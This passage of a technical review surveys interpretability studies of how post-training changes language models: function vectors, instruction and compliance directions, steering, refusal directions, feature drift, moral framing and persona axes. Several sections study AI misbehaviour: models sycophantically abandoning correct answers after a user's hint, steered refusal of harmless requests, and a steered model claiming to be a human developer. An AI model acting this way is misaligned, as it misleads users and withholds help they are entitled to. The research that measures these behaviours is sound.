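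The vector can also override examples that are still in the prompt. In one test, the examples showed how to name the next letter of the alphabet, but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for capitalizing a letter. The model capitalized the letter 77% of the time. When the examples showed verbs being changed to the past tense and the inserted vector came from "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

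Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to particular attention heads. For each task $t$, they averaged the output of every head $j$ over prompts that the model answered correctly, which gave $\bar a_j^t$. They then spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples. Finally, they put one head's average output back into the spoiled prompt $\tilde x$ and measured how much more probable the right answer $y$ became:

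$$\mathrm{CIE}_j = p(y \mid \tilde x,\; a_j := \bar a_j^t) - p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, the function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of ten heads, $v_t = \sum_j \bar a_j^t$. These are the heads with the largest average effect across tasks. Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

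The vector seems to trigger a computation instead of supplying the answer. Its effect dropped sharply in the late layers, whereas a vector that simply added the right words to the output should work in any layer. It also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours". Todd and colleagues also built substitute vectors that promoted the same 100 top words as the originals. Using the substitutes instead of the originals reduced accuracy from 48% to 5% for antonyms and from 83% to 58% for capital cities. The drop for capitals was perhaps smaller because a list of capitals is already much of what that task requires.

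Some function vectors can be combined by adding and subtracting them. Given ten examples, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in a list 32% of the time. Todd's group added the vector for "copy the last item" to the one for "give the capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, accuracy was 60%. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms, where accuracy was 7%.

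Researchers have not settled how these vectors form. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. But both 2023 studies used base models, so a network can represent a task in a compact, usable form without post-training.

### Whether instructions produce the same vector

The words "Map a country to its capital city" specify the same task as a list of countries and capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted Todd's method to compare the two kinds of prompt. An instruction has no example answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with uninformative text of similar length and probability. This text came from the model itself, from Wikipedia or from instructions for other tasks.

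When Davidson and colleagues added the resulting vectors to prompts with neither instructions nor examples, average accuracy on about 50 tasks rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The attention heads that mattered most for instructions were mostly different from those that mattered most for examples. The top 20 heads for each had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, with the same counts in the base and tuned versions.

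Adding the instruction vector and the example vector together usually worked better than adding either one alone. The two may carry different information, but for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from the stronger intervention. A mismatch test gives better evidence of a difference. Davidson's group built vectors from the heads important for instructions, using those heads' activity on examples. They also built vectors from the heads important for examples, using those heads' activity on instructions. Both mixtures did worse than the matched vectors, and the second usually did worst. The heads that matter for instructions thus seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads that matter for examples contribute less to following instructions.

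These results don't rule out a common representation that the method misses. The method covers only attention heads, and it more easily detects information that a few heads carry. The effects of instructions were spread across more heads than those of examples, so the method may capture less of what an instruction does.

Post-training made the instruction vectors more effective. In OLMo 2 7B, the gains came after SFT and again after DPO, while the final RL stage made little difference. Vectors extracted from examples already worked well in the base model. Davidson's group extracted vectors only from prompts that a model answered correctly, so wrong answers alone can't explain why the base model's instruction vectors were weaker.

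The group then added instruction vectors from tuned models to the matching base models. In three of the five base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B), accuracy rose nearly to the level the same vectors reached in the tuned models. In the two smaller Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. At least some base models can therefore respond to an instruction vector that they do not reliably produce themselves.

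### Can it fly? One instruction from prompt to result

Function vectors come from the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both the instruction and the question. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier position, the last token of the instruction. They used the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their main tests paired tasks that had the same queries but different instructions. Given an adjective, the model had to state its comparative or its antonym. Given an animal, it had to state its typical colour or whether it can fly.

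The full instruction for the last task is "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The experimenters first run the model on this instruction followed by an animal, such as "sparrow", and save the residual stream at the instruction's final full stop. Next they run it on a meaningless filler token followed by "sparrow", which gives the model no reason to answer "yes". They then repeat the second run, but replace the filler token's activity in one or more layers with the activity saved from the full stop.

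To measure the effect, they rank all tokens by probability and compare the position $r$ of the right answer with and without the patch:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{r_{\text{patched}}} - \frac{1}{r_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

If "yes" moves from 20th place to 5th, the gain is $1/5 - 1/20 = 0.15$. In the 1-billion-parameter base model, the best pair of layers for this task was 4 and 8 (of 16, counting from 0), with an average gain of 0.17. In the SFT and DPO versions, the best pair was 3 and 7, with gains of 0.05 and 0.04 respectively.

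Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the model processes the instruction before the query. Token order guarantees part of this, because a token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens. The activity at the full stop therefore can't depend on the animal, which comes later. The experiment shows that this activity is enough to recover some of the task. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on this activity alone, because in an ordinary run later tokens can also attend to the instruction's individual words.

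The gains are also modest, and they don't necessarily mean that the model solved the task. A patch would improve the right answer's rank if it made both "yes" and "no" more likely, whatever the animal. On two of four additional tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, counting objects and interpreting indirect replies, patching one or two layers did not noticeably improve the right answer's rank in any of the 1-billion-parameter models.

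The table shows the largest gain from patching one or two layers for each of the main tasks.

| Task | 1B base | 1B SFT | 1B DPO | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

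By this measure, post-training did not make the digest more useful. In the smaller models the base version did at least as well on every task, and in the larger ones no version was consistently best. But the measure depends on the answer's starting rank. Moving from third place to second adds 0.17, while moving from 100th to 20th adds only 0.04. The tuned models did better on the flying task when the measure was the answer's raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities. The best patches raised that score by about 4 in the two tuned 1-billion-parameter models, but even the best patch lowered it slightly in the base model. Bigoulaeva's group relied mainly on ranks because a patch can raise every token's score at once.

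A linear probe of the digest gave a clearer result. The group used a language model to help write 200 versions of each instruction, then trained the probe to identify from the activity which task an instruction described. The probe was right more than 98% of the time for both base and tuned models, so base models already distinguish the instructions. It is less certain how far this reflects meaning, because different ways of asking for an antonym often share words such as "opposite", and even an untrained network passes on traces of the input words.

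### Whether two layers do more than the sum of each

Bigoulaeva and colleagues' most unusual claim is that digests are superadditive. If $f(i)$ is the effect of patching layer $i$ alone and $f(i,j)$ is the effect of patching layers $i$ and $j$ together, the claim is that

$$f(i,j) \ge f(i) + f(j)$$

If this is generally true, methods that test one component at a time will underestimate components that work in combination. Results from the flying task fit the claim. In the 1-billion-parameter base model, patching layers 4 and 8 together gave a gain of 0.17. No single layer gave more than about 0.05, so the separate gains from these two layers would add up to at most about 0.10. Patching some sets of three layers raised the gain further, to as much as 0.22.

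Other results contradict it. On the colour task, layers 6 and 7 of the same model gave gains of 0.11 and 0.10 separately but only 0.14 together. On the antonym task in the DPO version, layers 0 and 3 gave 0.10 and 0.11 separately and 0.07 together, less than either layer alone.

The paper reports statistical tests with extraordinarily small p-values in support of the inequality, but these tests seem to contain an error. For each sample, the experimenters recorded 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it did not. An average of 0.99 over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.01. Comparing this average with 50, as though it were a percentage, gives

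$$t = \frac{0.99 - 50}{0.01} = -4901$$

They report this value and also −4,999, which an average of 0.01 would give. That average would mean the inequality held for one sample in a hundred. By the same calculation, it held for 57% of samples for the best pair in the base model's flying task, 62% in the SFT version and 51% in the DPO version. Ties also count as successes, including cases where neither patch has any effect.

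Even when the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, the cause may be the use of reciprocal rank as the measure. Suppose that each patch alone would move the answer from 20th place to 10th, a gain of 0.05, and that their effects on the answer's score add up. If both together move it to 4th place, the gain is 0.20, twice the sum of the separate gains, even though the layers did not interact in their effects on the score.

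Patching two layers might also really work better for a simple reason. In an ordinary run, the full stop keeps taking in information from the rest of the instruction as it passes through the layers. The filler token has no instruction to draw on, so a digest inserted in layer 4 may come to differ from what it would be in an ordinary run, and a second patch in layer 8 would correct it. The layers would then depend on one another without having a special joint representation.

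### Whether tuning lets the digest select a circuit

If base models form much the same digests as tuned ones, post-training must change something else. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that it enables the digest to select a circuit, the set of attention heads that processes the query. In their account, different instructions use much the same heads in early layers and task-specific heads in later ones, and this selection requires instruction tuning.

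To trace these circuits, they treated the network as linear for one input at a time. A simple neural layer computes a weighted sum, switches off the units with negative values and computes another weighted sum. Once the input is fixed, it is also fixed which units are on. The layer then acts on its input $x$ as a single matrix,

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = W_2 D W_1 x$$

where the diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. With similar substitutions elsewhere, the output becomes a sum over paths, each leading from one input token through a series of heads to the answer. There are far too many paths to list, so the group followed each head only to the one, two or three tokens it attended to most. They kept the paths that placed the correct answer among the top 100 tokens.

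In most tasks, more of these paths started from the last token of the instruction than from any other position. In the flying task, however, the most paths started from the full stop after "state whether or not it can fly", where the instruction is complete except for the output format. This fits the idea that models summarize an instruction as soon as they can.

The group traced paths only in the 1-billion-parameter models because of the memory required. The similarity scores in the main text compare settings of the tracing method (following one token per head or two) on the same task, so they don't test whether circuits differ by task. An appendix does compare the antonym and comparative tasks. Each score below is the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in either. In each cell, the left number comes from following one token per head and the right number from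 following two.

| Model | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.58 |
| SFT | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| DPO | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.83 |

Early layers use similar heads for both tasks. Layers 6 to 9 are the only ones where the tuned models consistently differ more between tasks than the base model does. In the last layers, the base model can differ more than either tuned version, depending on how many tokens the method follows. So the base model also seems to have task-specific processing, and post-training may have moved or sharpened some of it. One pair of tasks in one small model is too little evidence for the stronger claim that tuning is indispensable.

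Tracing also shows only which heads are active. Showing that the digest selects them would require an intervention, such as inserting the digest for "state its colour" into a prompt about flying and checking whether both the later heads and the answer change. Hendel and colleagues did a similar experiment with vectors derived from examples, and the answers changed. They used base models, so an inserted vector can redirect later processing without instruction tuning. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites related work in which these vectors and the computation that uses them emerged together during training.

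Davidson's results suggest the same for instructions, since three base models carried out tasks when given vectors from their tuned versions. The part of the network that responds to the vector was therefore largely in place before tuning, and tuning seems to have made written instructions produce it more reliably. This fits the re-routing account of post-training, and is one of several cases in which a base model encodes something it fails to use. Alternatively, vectors from tuned models may also make a model more likely to answer briefly instead of continuing the text, whatever the task. Inserting a tuned model's vector for the wrong task would help distinguish the two explanations, because if the general effect is responsible, the wrong vector should help almost as much as the right one.

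### Predicting whether a model will comply

A model can represent an instruction without obeying it. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked for internal activity that predicts compliance. They paired 100 writing tasks, such as drafting a résumé, with five types of instruction that a program can check, such as including or avoiding certain keywords. They then trained linear probes to predict compliance from the activity of four tuned models just before the response began.

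The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new writing tasks. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes averaged only 0.50 to 0.56 on new types of instruction, and training on 25 types instead of five did not help. Heo and colleagues conclude that the models have no general direction for "this instruction will be followed".

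The probes may score well on new tasks simply by recognizing the type of instruction and predicting its usual success rate. Some types are easier than others. One model, Phi-3, always succeeded when asked to use a keyword a set number of times. The probes could learn these differences if they were trained on all five types together, as the description of the experiment suggests. They would then do fairly well on new writing tasks but fail on new types of instruction, which is the pattern Heo's group found. Testing the probes within each type separately would show whether this explains the scores.

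Adding the direction to the activity in the last layer raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% in Mistral 7B. Adding random directions lowered compliance. The main experiments used the same prompts to find and test the direction, but results were only slightly worse with separate test prompts.

To find out what the compliance direction represents, Heo and colleagues changed 20 prompts by substituting a more familiar writing task, making the instruction easier, or rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. Rewording shifted the model's activity most closely along the compliance direction, so they suggest that compliance depends more on phrasing than on difficulty. This could help explain why small changes to a prompt sometimes work. However, all 20 prompts told the model to avoid certain keywords, and the test covered only two Llama 2 models. It also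 didn't measure whether the models complied after the shift.

### Steering a model to follow an instruction

Better steering results come from directions for particular instructions. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, ran models on pairs of requests that differed only in whether they included an instruction, such as "ensuring the output is valid JSON". Averaging the difference in activity over many pairs cancels most of what is specific to each request:

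$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{+} - h_i\big), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i$ are the activity with and without the instruction. For a new request, they replaced $h$ with $h + (\bar z - h\cdot u)\,u$, where $\bar z$ is the average value of $h^{+}\cdot u$. This sets the activity along $u$ to its average level when the instruction is present.

With no instruction in the prompt, four tuned models met format requirements about 10% of the time by accident and about 30% of the time with steering. When the prompt included the instruction, steering still improved two of the four. Steering could also vary length smoothly, and stronger steering towards brevity shortened Phi-3's movie plot from 324 words to 23. But steering failed on instructions whose content varies from case to case, such as ending with a particular sentence, probably because averaging removes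 the sentence. Stolfo and colleagues also found that vectors from tuned Gemma 2 models could steer the base versions. In the 2-billion-parameter model, these vectors worked better than the base model's own, much as in Davidson's experiments.

A vector computed from one wording of an instruction may not represent the instruction in general. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, found that a vector computed from a single sentence barely worked when they rephrased the instruction. So they used six versions, including translations and questions, and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were consistently active when the instruction was present. One feature responded to phrases such as "translated from Russian" and "from Yiddish to Hebrew". No single feature was enough to steer the model, so they added the 15 most responsive features together. With the instruction in the better of two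 positions, the model complied fully 23% of the time, and 64% by a looser standard. For the instruction to translate into French, two of the 15 features seemed unrelated to translation, so a feature's presence in an effective steering vector doesn't establish that it represents the instruction.

### Why steering may not reveal the normal mechanism

The clearest example comes from instructions to avoid a word. Stolfo's group first computed a vector from requests such as "ensure the word 'step' does not appear in the answer". Adding this vector would have made "step" more likely, presumably because mentioning a word activates the model's representation of it, even in an instruction to avoid it. They instead computed a vector from requests to include the word and subtracted it, which worked. When a model obeys the written instruction to avoid a word, it must rely on something other than the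 activity captured by the first vector, because that activity promotes the word.

A short calculation shows how this can happen more generally. For a small change $\Delta h$ in a layer's activity, the log-probability of a compliant answer changes by about

$$\Delta \log p \approx g \cdot \Delta h$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to each coordinate. Take a layer with two coordinates and $g = (1,1)$. If a written instruction changes the activity by $(0.2, 0)$, it raises the log-probability by 0.2. An experimenter who adds $(0, 0.2)$ gets exactly the same increase, although the instruction leaves the second coordinate unchanged. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that instructions normally act through it.

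This objection applies less to vectors computed from the instruction's own effect, such as those for format, because the instruction does change activity along them. But these vectors can still mix the part that produces compliance with parts that merely accompany it, such as traces of the instruction's words. To test whether compliance depends on a direction, researchers can leave the instruction in the prompt and hold activity along that direction at the level it has when the instruction is absent. If compliance falls, the direction contributes to normal behaviour. If it doesn't, the model may be using another route, or it may have several that can replace one another.

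## Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training

Intervention experiments showed that some base models can carry out an instruction when given the right vector from their tuned version. Researchers can study more directly what post-training does to a concept by giving a base model and the assistant built from it the same inputs and comparing their internal activity. The two networks share an architecture, a vocabulary and all of their pretraining, so systematic differences between them come from post-training.

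Researchers want to know whether the assistant still represents the concept, whether the representation has moved in activation space, and whether it now affects behaviour differently. Probes address the first question and interventions address the third, as they do in a single model. For the second, researchers test one model's probe on the other or measure the angle between the two models' directions for the concept.

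### Giving both models the same prompt

Comparisons of base and tuned models can depend on the prompt format. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In chat format, four of six base models answered hardly any questions correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Tuning therefore seemed to make four models more suggestible. When both versions of each model received plain text instead, the increase vanished or reversed in three of those four. Across all six models, tuning significantly lowered the rate in four and raised it in one.

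Plain text only partly removes the problem. Laubrock scored the models' judgments of authorship with $d'$, which is zero for guessing and increases as a model gets better at separating human and AI texts. With identical prompts, post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average. But moving the question from after the text to before it changed the estimated effect of post-training for a given model and set of texts by 0.30 on average, compared with a typical effect size of 0.43. A comparison that uses only one prompt may therefore reflect the choice of prompt almost as much as the training.

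### Facts and truth

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence before and after post-training, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with two tuned versions, the developer's Instruct model and one whose only post-training was SFT on the public Tülu data. The two tuned Llama models were trained separately from the same base model, not in successive stages of one recipe.

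To locate knowledge, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four labelled examples, the model had to call each statement TRUE or FALSE. Du and colleagues ran the false statement, copied in the activity from the true one at a single token and layer, and recorded

$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Repeating this for every token and layer produced a map of where the decisive information was. For the Llama models, each tuned model's map correlated with the base model's map at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

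Some of this agreement was unavoidable because the two statements differ only in the city. In any model that answers correctly, the information that determines the answer has to enter at the city's name and reach the last token. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences.

When Du and colleagues copied activity between models, the tuned models could nearly always use activity from the base model, but the base model often failed to use activity from the tuned models. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones. However, a failed transfer shows only that the base model's later layers could not use the tuned model's activity, which might contain the same information in a slightly different form.

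To find a direction for truthfulness, they subtracted each model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones. The resulting directions were very similar in the base and tuned models. A probe based on the base model's direction classified statements in Llama Instruct about as well as one based on Llama Instruct's own direction. The two probes differed by at most 3.8 percentage points across six datasets, and the base model's probe did better on three of them.

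The base model's direction also worked for steering. Let $P$ be the average value of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ on false statements, and $\tilde P$ its value after adding the direction. The effect is then the share of the possible change that actually occurs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

A similar formula applies to true statements. In Llama Instruct, the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90 on the six datasets, and Llama Instruct's own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88.

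These results are strong evidence that post-training preserved the direction, but what it represents is less certain. Du's group measured it at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write TRUE or FALSE. The direction may partly encode the coming word instead of the truth of the statement, and adding it would then flip the answer simply by changing which word the model writes. However, in Laubrock's tests on negated statements, probes at the same position succeeded even where base models answered badly, so those models must have encoded more than the word they were about to write.

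Du and colleagues also tried to explain why tuned models tend to be more overconfident than base models. They examined entropy neurons, which have large output weights but hardly affect the ranking of tokens. These neurons act somewhat like a temperature setting, making all predictions more or less certain at once. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so Du's group concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. But they compared only the weights, and the same neurons could still be more or less active after tuning.

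### Refusal and the concept of harm

For refusal, by contrast, Du and colleagues found very little similarity between the direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and those in the tuned versions. They computed each model's direction from the difference in average activity between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The base model already began its response with a refusal phrase for 21% of harmful requests, compared with 98 to 99% for the tuned versions.

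To test the directions' effect, the researchers added them to a model's activity while it handled harmless requests. The table shows how often each Llama model then refused.

| Direction added | Base | SFT version | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From the SFT version | – | 100% | 98% |
| From Instruct | – | – | 100% |

Du and colleagues describe the base model's direction as having limited transferability. That description fits the Instruct model well but the SFT version less well, since the direction made the SFT version refuse most harmless requests. The SFT version's own direction worked almost perfectly in the Instruct model, even though different developers had tuned the two from the same base model on different data. This suggests that different post-training recipes can lead a base model to much the same mechanism for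 refusing.

Base models may still have a concept of harm despite the low similarity. A base model rarely refuses, so the difference between its activity on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their subject matter. In an assistant, the difference also includes preparation for a refusal. The directions could therefore differ even if both models recognized harmful requests equally well. Du's group also used the layer and token position at which a direction worked best, and if these differed between models, that alone would reduce the similarity.

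### Old features in new places

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to test whether the base model's concepts survive post-training. If new concepts replaced them, an autoencoder fitted to the base model should reconstruct the assistant's activations poorly. Marks and colleagues cite four reports, including one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that such autoencoders typically transfer well to the post-trained model.

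*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on six pairs of base models and assistants from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The autoencoders had 65,536 features and were fitted to the base models' activity on web text. Switching the text from web pages to chats raised the unexplained share of the variation by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the assistant added only another 2 to 3%. Both increases were very small for Qwen2.5, which the paper attributes to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

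Galichin and colleagues tested whether the reconstruction works only because the two models have nearly identical activity. They selected tokens of web text on which the cosine similarity between the models' activity was below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the reconstruction was closer to the assistant's activity than the base model's activity was, with an error 0.3 to 0.7 times as large. Only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model on such a token were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that post-training changes when existing features are active and does not need to create new ones.

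One study tested the idea on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For both the base model and the assistant, it listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. The study then used each list to build the best approximation of the assistant's refusal direction. Adding the approximation from the assistant's list to the assistant's activity made it refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Adding the approximation from the base model's list produced refusals less than 5% of the time. Features that already existed in the base model had therefore come to respond to harmful requests, and they contributed to refusal.

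The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the real direction, so it accounted for $0.51^2$, or about 26%, of the direction's squared length. The rest could consist of other old features or of something new. The assistant's activity also came from the last token of the chat template, while the base model's came from a line break after the request, which may explain some of the difference between the two lists.

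Good reconstruction can't rule out new concepts, because an autoencoder with 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can express almost any new direction as a sum of old ones. If an assistant always combined features for danger, requests and apology in one fixed pattern, and later layers responded only to that pattern, it would be reasonable to call the pattern a new concept made from old parts.

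### Moral framing that a base model encodes but does not use

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop paper by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied how the description of an event affects moral verdicts. The researchers took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and described each event in sympathetic, condemning and neutral terms. They asked the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B for a yes-or-no verdict on the actions.

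A linear probe could tell sympathetic from condemning descriptions with 92% accuracy in the base model and 97% in the assistant. The two models' verdicts differed far more. For both descriptions of each event, Konrad and colleagues measured the score (logit) of "Yes" minus that of "No". On average, this difference was 12.18 higher for the sympathetic description than for the condemning one in the assistant, but only 0.04 higher in the base model, which is indistinguishable from zero.

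To explain this, they compared two directions. The framing direction $\delta$ is the average difference in activity between sympathetic and condemning descriptions. The judgment direction $u$ is the difference between the output vectors for "Yes" and "No". Their alignment is

$$\rho = \cos(\delta, u) = \frac{\delta\cdot u}{\lVert \delta\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

At layer 25 of 34, $\rho$ was 0.31 in the assistant and 0.04 in the base model, a ratio of 8.4 before rounding. Comparing each model at its own best layer gives a ratio of about 6. Neither ratio means much, because $\rho$ in the base model is so close to zero that a small change in it would change the ratio greatly. The angle between the directions is easier to interpret. At each model's best layer, it was about 87 degrees in the base model and 72 degrees in the assistant.

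The formula also shows why a probe cannot reveal whether a model uses a concept. If the verdict is the product $u\cdot h$, then changing the framing shifts it by

$$u\cdot\delta = \rho\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

A probe's accuracy depends on how large $\delta$ is compared with other variation between the dilemmas, not on $u$. With $\rho = 0$, a probe could be right every time even if the framing had no effect on the verdict. Showing that a base model "already has" a concept therefore also requires evidence about its outputs, and equal probe accuracy before and after tuning does not show that the concept has kept its function.

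Alignment is only a rough guide, because later layers can still transform the activity. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a peak alignment of 0.25, not far below the Gemma assistant's, but its verdicts shifted by only 3.6. Konrad and colleagues therefore also intervened on the Gemma assistant. Copying layer-20 activity from condemning runs into sympathetic ones recovered 89% of the difference in verdict, and copying in the other direction recovered 52%. When they replaced the output of ten attention heads with its average over all the dilemmas, the shift fell from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads had almost no effect.

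They report no such interventions on the base model, so the claim that framing has no causal effect there rests on its unchanged verdicts. Those verdicts may not be a fair test, because a base model may hardly treat the prompt as a yes-or-no question. When Laubrock asked the Gemma 3 base models whether statements were true, the models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the two answer words. A prompt with worked examples, like the one Du's group used, would have been a stronger test. The sympathetic tone must also affect how a base model continues a story, so the model didn't use the representation for this answer but must use it elsewhere.

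Two other papers suggest that moral content affects some outputs before tuning, even if it did not affect Gemma's verdicts. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers 13 open models and reports that base models already contain the small set of directions that affects moral endorsement, which SFT then reshapes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of individual attention heads on pairs of moral texts. Tuning barely changed how the total effect was divided among the heads, but it changed the total by between −48% (Llama 3.2 1B) and +20% (Qwen2.5 14B).

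### Stronger effects from existing components

Konrad and colleagues see their result as extending that of Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning strengthened Llama's existing mechanism for tracking entities in a text rather than building a new one. According to *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2024) found broader changes. Instruction tuning adjusted attention heads to pick up relationships relevant to the instruction and rotated the representations in the feed-forward layers towards users' tasks.

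Newer studies of sycophancy show that post-training can strengthen some attention heads while leaving others nearly unchanged. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. Among the early attention heads that carry a stated opinion, the ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed.

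An attention head's effect can grow even if its weights barely change, because its input may change. Gupta and colleagues found a small set of heads responsible for the tendency to follow hints. When they copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the assistant, it still abandoned its answers about as often as before, so the relevant change must be mostly outside those weights.

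Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. This was enough to make the model follow hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Adding a single vector to the base model's layer 12 activations had a similar effect. The vector was the difference between the SFT and base models' activations at the point where the answer begins. The hint-following heads seem to have already worked before tuning, and tuning made the chat format activate them.

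Laubrock's experiments support this account for other judgments. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other and found that the early layers accounted for most of the decline in judging authorship. Copying activity between versions showed that, from the middle layers on, activity at the tokens after the text carried the change, while activity on the text itself did not. For negated statements, the weights responsible were in the middle layers, and the encoding of the statement below that depth also contributed, strongly in one of four models. Post-training thus altered how the models processed the question as well as how they worded the answer, which shows that a change in what a concept affects can begin well before the last layers.

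### The Assistant among other characters

The same method can test whether post-training creates the character an assistant plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) began with three tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it 240 questions under five instructions per role. To get a vector for each role, they averaged the model's activity over the responses in which it actually adopted that role.

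They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles fell in a very similar order across models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default character, the Assistant, was only 3% of the range from one end. On the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle.

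Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activity in its default character minus its average activity across all the roles. Steering a tuned model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was asked for its name while playing a debugger, it normally gave its own, but when steered it answered as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

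Gemma 2 27B has a public base version, so Lu and colleagues ran the base model on the tuned model's responses and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical, which shows that the base model already distinguished the characters in much the same way. However, both models were processing the same text, and a bard's verse differs in style from a consultant's advice. Some of the similarity would therefore appear in any two models that represent style.

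In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions as they continued openings such as "My job is to". They collected 400 continuations for each opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more continuations in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose. It also made the models more likely to complete "I would describe myself as" with words such as "friendly" and "helpful".

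Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining data, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The steering results support the first claim, because the direction had a sensible meaning in models never trained as assistants. They do not show that this direction would stand out in the base models alone. The analysis of Gemma's activity is better evidence for that, but it covers only one base model.

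### How a comparison can make old features look new

Researchers use crosscoders to look for concepts that post-training added, by finding features whose vectors are nearly zero in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual way of fitting crosscoders can produce such features even when the base model has the concept.

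One cause is the penalty on vector length. Suppose that a feature contributes a vector of length $a$ to a model's activity, and that the crosscoder reconstructs it with a vector of length $d$. If the feature is active by itself with strength 1, the fit minimizes

$$(a-d)^2 + \lambda d, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2)$$

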